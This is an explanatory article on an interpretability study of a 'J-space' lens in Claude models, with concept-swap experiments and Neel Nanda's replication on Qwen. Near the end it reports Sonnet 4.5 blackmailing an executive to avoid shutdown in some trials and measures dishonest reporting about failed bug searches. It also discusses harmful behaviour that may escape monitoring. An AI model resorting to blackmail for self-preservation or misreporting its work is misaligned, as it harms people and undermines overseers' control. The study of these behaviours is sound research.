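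In the layers where the J-space has meaningful content, about 25 vectors are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. These vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read ranked in the lens's top 25 at any point, counting all these layers together, and only one or two did in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not reached yet. The vectors seem to have represented the category jointly.

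### From spiders to ants

Researchers can also use the lens to edit what a model is working with. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" appears in the lens, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amount of "spider" in the activation with the amount of "ant" and left the rest alone. With the two vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$,

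$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ computes how much of each vector is present, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. The pseudoinverse is needed because the spider and ant vectors probably point in similar directions, so they overlap. Suppose the spider vector is (1, 0), the ant vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the part of the activation in their plane is (3.3, 0.4). A plain dot product would give 2.3 units of "ant". The true amounts are 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", and swapping them gives (2.3, 2.4).

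After the exchange, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The researchers had replaced only the animal, so later layers evidently supplied the new animal's number of legs.

They repeated the test on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate concept. The answer that fitted the substituted concept became the top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves. Both swaps should take effect at the same depth if the "spider" vector already contains some "8" and so changes the answer directly.

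To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can work out 21, then 42, then 49, and all three numbers appeared in the lens in that order. Replacing 21 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5 favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, while replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 therefore depended on which intermediate result it replaced. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space.

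The model might still hold other copies of each concept that work equally well. To check, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. The part inside held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. Some of this gap is expected, because the lens selects directions for their influence on the output. But here the influence had to pass through another step of reasoning, which the lens does not select for.

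### Sixteen uses for one edit

If many parts of the model read the same format, one edit should work for many tasks. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that apply 16 functions to a concept, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. For France, they asked about its capital, main language and continent. They then made the same edit for each question, replacing "France" with "China", and the model gave the answers for China.

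The right answer for the substituted concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101 (53%). Results differed widely between categories. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Models may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that do not match the tokens.

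The format is also limited to the layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network, which carry lasting, abstract content. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens returns noise, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next word. One experiment, whose results could be measured without the lens, suggests that the lower boundary is more than a side effect of the lens. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about the 38% mark it settled sharply on one country or the other.

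In the middle layers, the model's MLP layers also amplify the J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but give no such boost to the output directions of single neurons. The way the lens works may explain part of this, since directions that later layers amplify will tend to have large effects on the output. It can't explain all of it, because early layers don't amplify their J-lens vectors, which the researchers computed in the same way.

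Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying these vectors between tokens. Gurnee and colleagues picked out the top 1% of heads in the middle layers and switched them off. In one test, they added a concept to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. With these heads off, it named the concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. On ordinary text, switching them off changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads.

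### What bypasses the J-space

A lot of processing does not use the J-space, even when it contains the relevant concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a question or instruction about the passage.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
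| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but the model relied on it only for the first three. Seeing a concept in the J-space therefore does not show that the model is using it.

The reverse also happens. When the model continued a text with lines of similar length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions. The model answered 46, and a swap changed the answer to 65. The same information can evidently stay out of the J-space or enter it, depending on the task.

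To test how much the model relies on the J-space overall, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, sparing those for words the model was about to say. Even when they did this across many layers, the model was almost as good at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or grammar, and finding an answer in a given text. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero. Sonnet 4.5 also fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. Performance on school mathematics dropped much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

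The automatic tasks make it harder to monitor a model through its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful behaviour might leave no trace there if training has made it routine. In a comparison with natural language autoencoders, an auditing agent used the lens to investigate the case in which Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The lens showed nothing specifically Russian until the user mentioned vodka, whereas the autoencoders did so earlier. The information may have been outside the J-space, or the autoencoders may have invented it, and we can't tell which from either tool.

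Changing a concept that enters the J-space can change the model's behaviour. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials with the vectors for these words in place, and in 13 with them removed.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to write to the J-space through training. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one, then tested it without interruptions. When the model reported on failed searches for software bugs, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is an outright false claim. Removing 176 vectors for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22.

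### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review the work, and he tried to reproduce it on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) accepts the central claim that models keep some intermediate concepts in a kind of working memory, which he had already suspected. He argues that if many computations produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, a consistent direction for it is efficient, like a clear interface in well-written code. A concept that only one computation passes to one other may not use the shared direction. He is less sure about the detailed properties of the J-space, some of which might have other explanations or might not carry over to other models.

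Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for the two-step questions. The vector for Paris might be close to the sum of a "France" vector and a "capital city" vector. Replacing "France" with "Italy" would move the output towards Rome without the model taking any step from a country to its capital. He thinks this is unlikely in the Claude models, because in the middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the answer.

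In Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy to require two real steps. His results on the other tests were mixed:

| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Reproduced |
| Recognising misspelt words | Reproduced |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying other text | Moderate success |
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | Weak but positive effect |
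| Division of the network into bands of layers | Similar, but less clean |
| Planned rhymes | Not reproduced |
| Arithmetic steps | Not reproduced |

He says the failures may come from mistakes in his team's experiments or from Qwen being a weaker model. Either way, the most impressive evidence of step-by-step reasoning still comes only from experiments by Anthropic's researchers on the company's models.

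Nanda also doubts some of the practical results. Removing the vectors for "fake" and "fictional" may simply stop the model from writing that a scenario is a test, and what it writes influences what it does next. He expects the lens to help suggest explanations of strange behaviour but not confirm them, and he predicts many false positives.

Nanda's team also found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. A token meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens after puns, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks. When the researchers suppressed it and three similar tokens, the model more often treated "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as advice about breakfast rather than as a pun. If this holds up, the J-space may sometimes contain a label for the operation a model is about to perform as well as the concepts it operates on. Nanda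 calls the result preliminary, and suppressing the tokens may have damaged the model in other ways.

### A vocabulary without a grammar

The lens covers only concepts that are a single token. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black", and a longer idea may not show up at all. Gurnee and colleagues partly fixed this by having Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and averaging the activations at the end. Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed Claude's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the method sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

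A list of words also does not show how the concepts are related. If the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", you cannot tell which belongs to which. Someone reading the sculptor's orders this way would know that a message mentioned a height and an expression, but not which figure they were for. The binding tags in earlier models suggest that language models track such relations, but nobody has shown how tags and J-lens vectors work together.

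The result fits Ruthenis's expectation of a shared format better than his reason for it. He expected specialised modules to develop such a format because they need to communicate. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the transformer does not start out divided into modules either. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, so reusing results across layers may be enough to produce a shared format, with or without modules.

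That would make the interface approach less dependent on modularity, but also less powerful. If a module has a narrow boundary, researchers can list everything that enters it. The J-space has no such boundary, and more than 90% of the variance in the activations lies outside it. When Gurnee and colleagues tried building attribution graphs with J-lens vectors as the nodes, most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the activations that those vectors didn't capture. They also don't know how a concept gets into the J-space. According to Nanda, the lens finds a model's variables but usually reveals little about the algorithms that compute them.

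It also gives access to the concepts the model is using at a given moment, not to its stored knowledge. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes one answer but not what the model knows about spiders. Ruthenis's largest hope was for write access to the world-model itself, which these experiments do not provide.

### Does this work have to wait for AGI?

Ruthenis thought that researchers could begin studying these interfaces only once an AGI exists. The lens gets around one part of the difficulty, that two models may use different codes. If a second model stores as $Mh$ what the first stores as $h$, and its later layers undo the change, its average Jacobian is $J_\ell M^{-1}$, and

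$$(J_\ell M^{-1})(M h) = J_\ell h$$

so the lens gives the same words for both. Researchers do not need the models to share a code, because they can compute a new lens for each one.

Building a lens also takes little data and compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts worked nearly as well as a thousand. Nanda's team built a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs. It seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it closely. In this case, researchers could study an interface without an AGI or years of manual analysis, using a general tool of the kind Ruthenis preferred.

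The method depends on future models continuing to represent their intermediate concepts in a way that corresponds to words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that today's models do so because writing tokens is the only way they can act. Nanda suggests that many computations need to use the same direction for each concept, and that the direction for saying the word is a natural choice. He warns that this could change in models trained to reason at length in vectors instead of text, whose representations might drift away from human language. Researchers could check for that drift by testing the lens on each new model, but the existing tests use problems where people already know which intermediate concept should appear.
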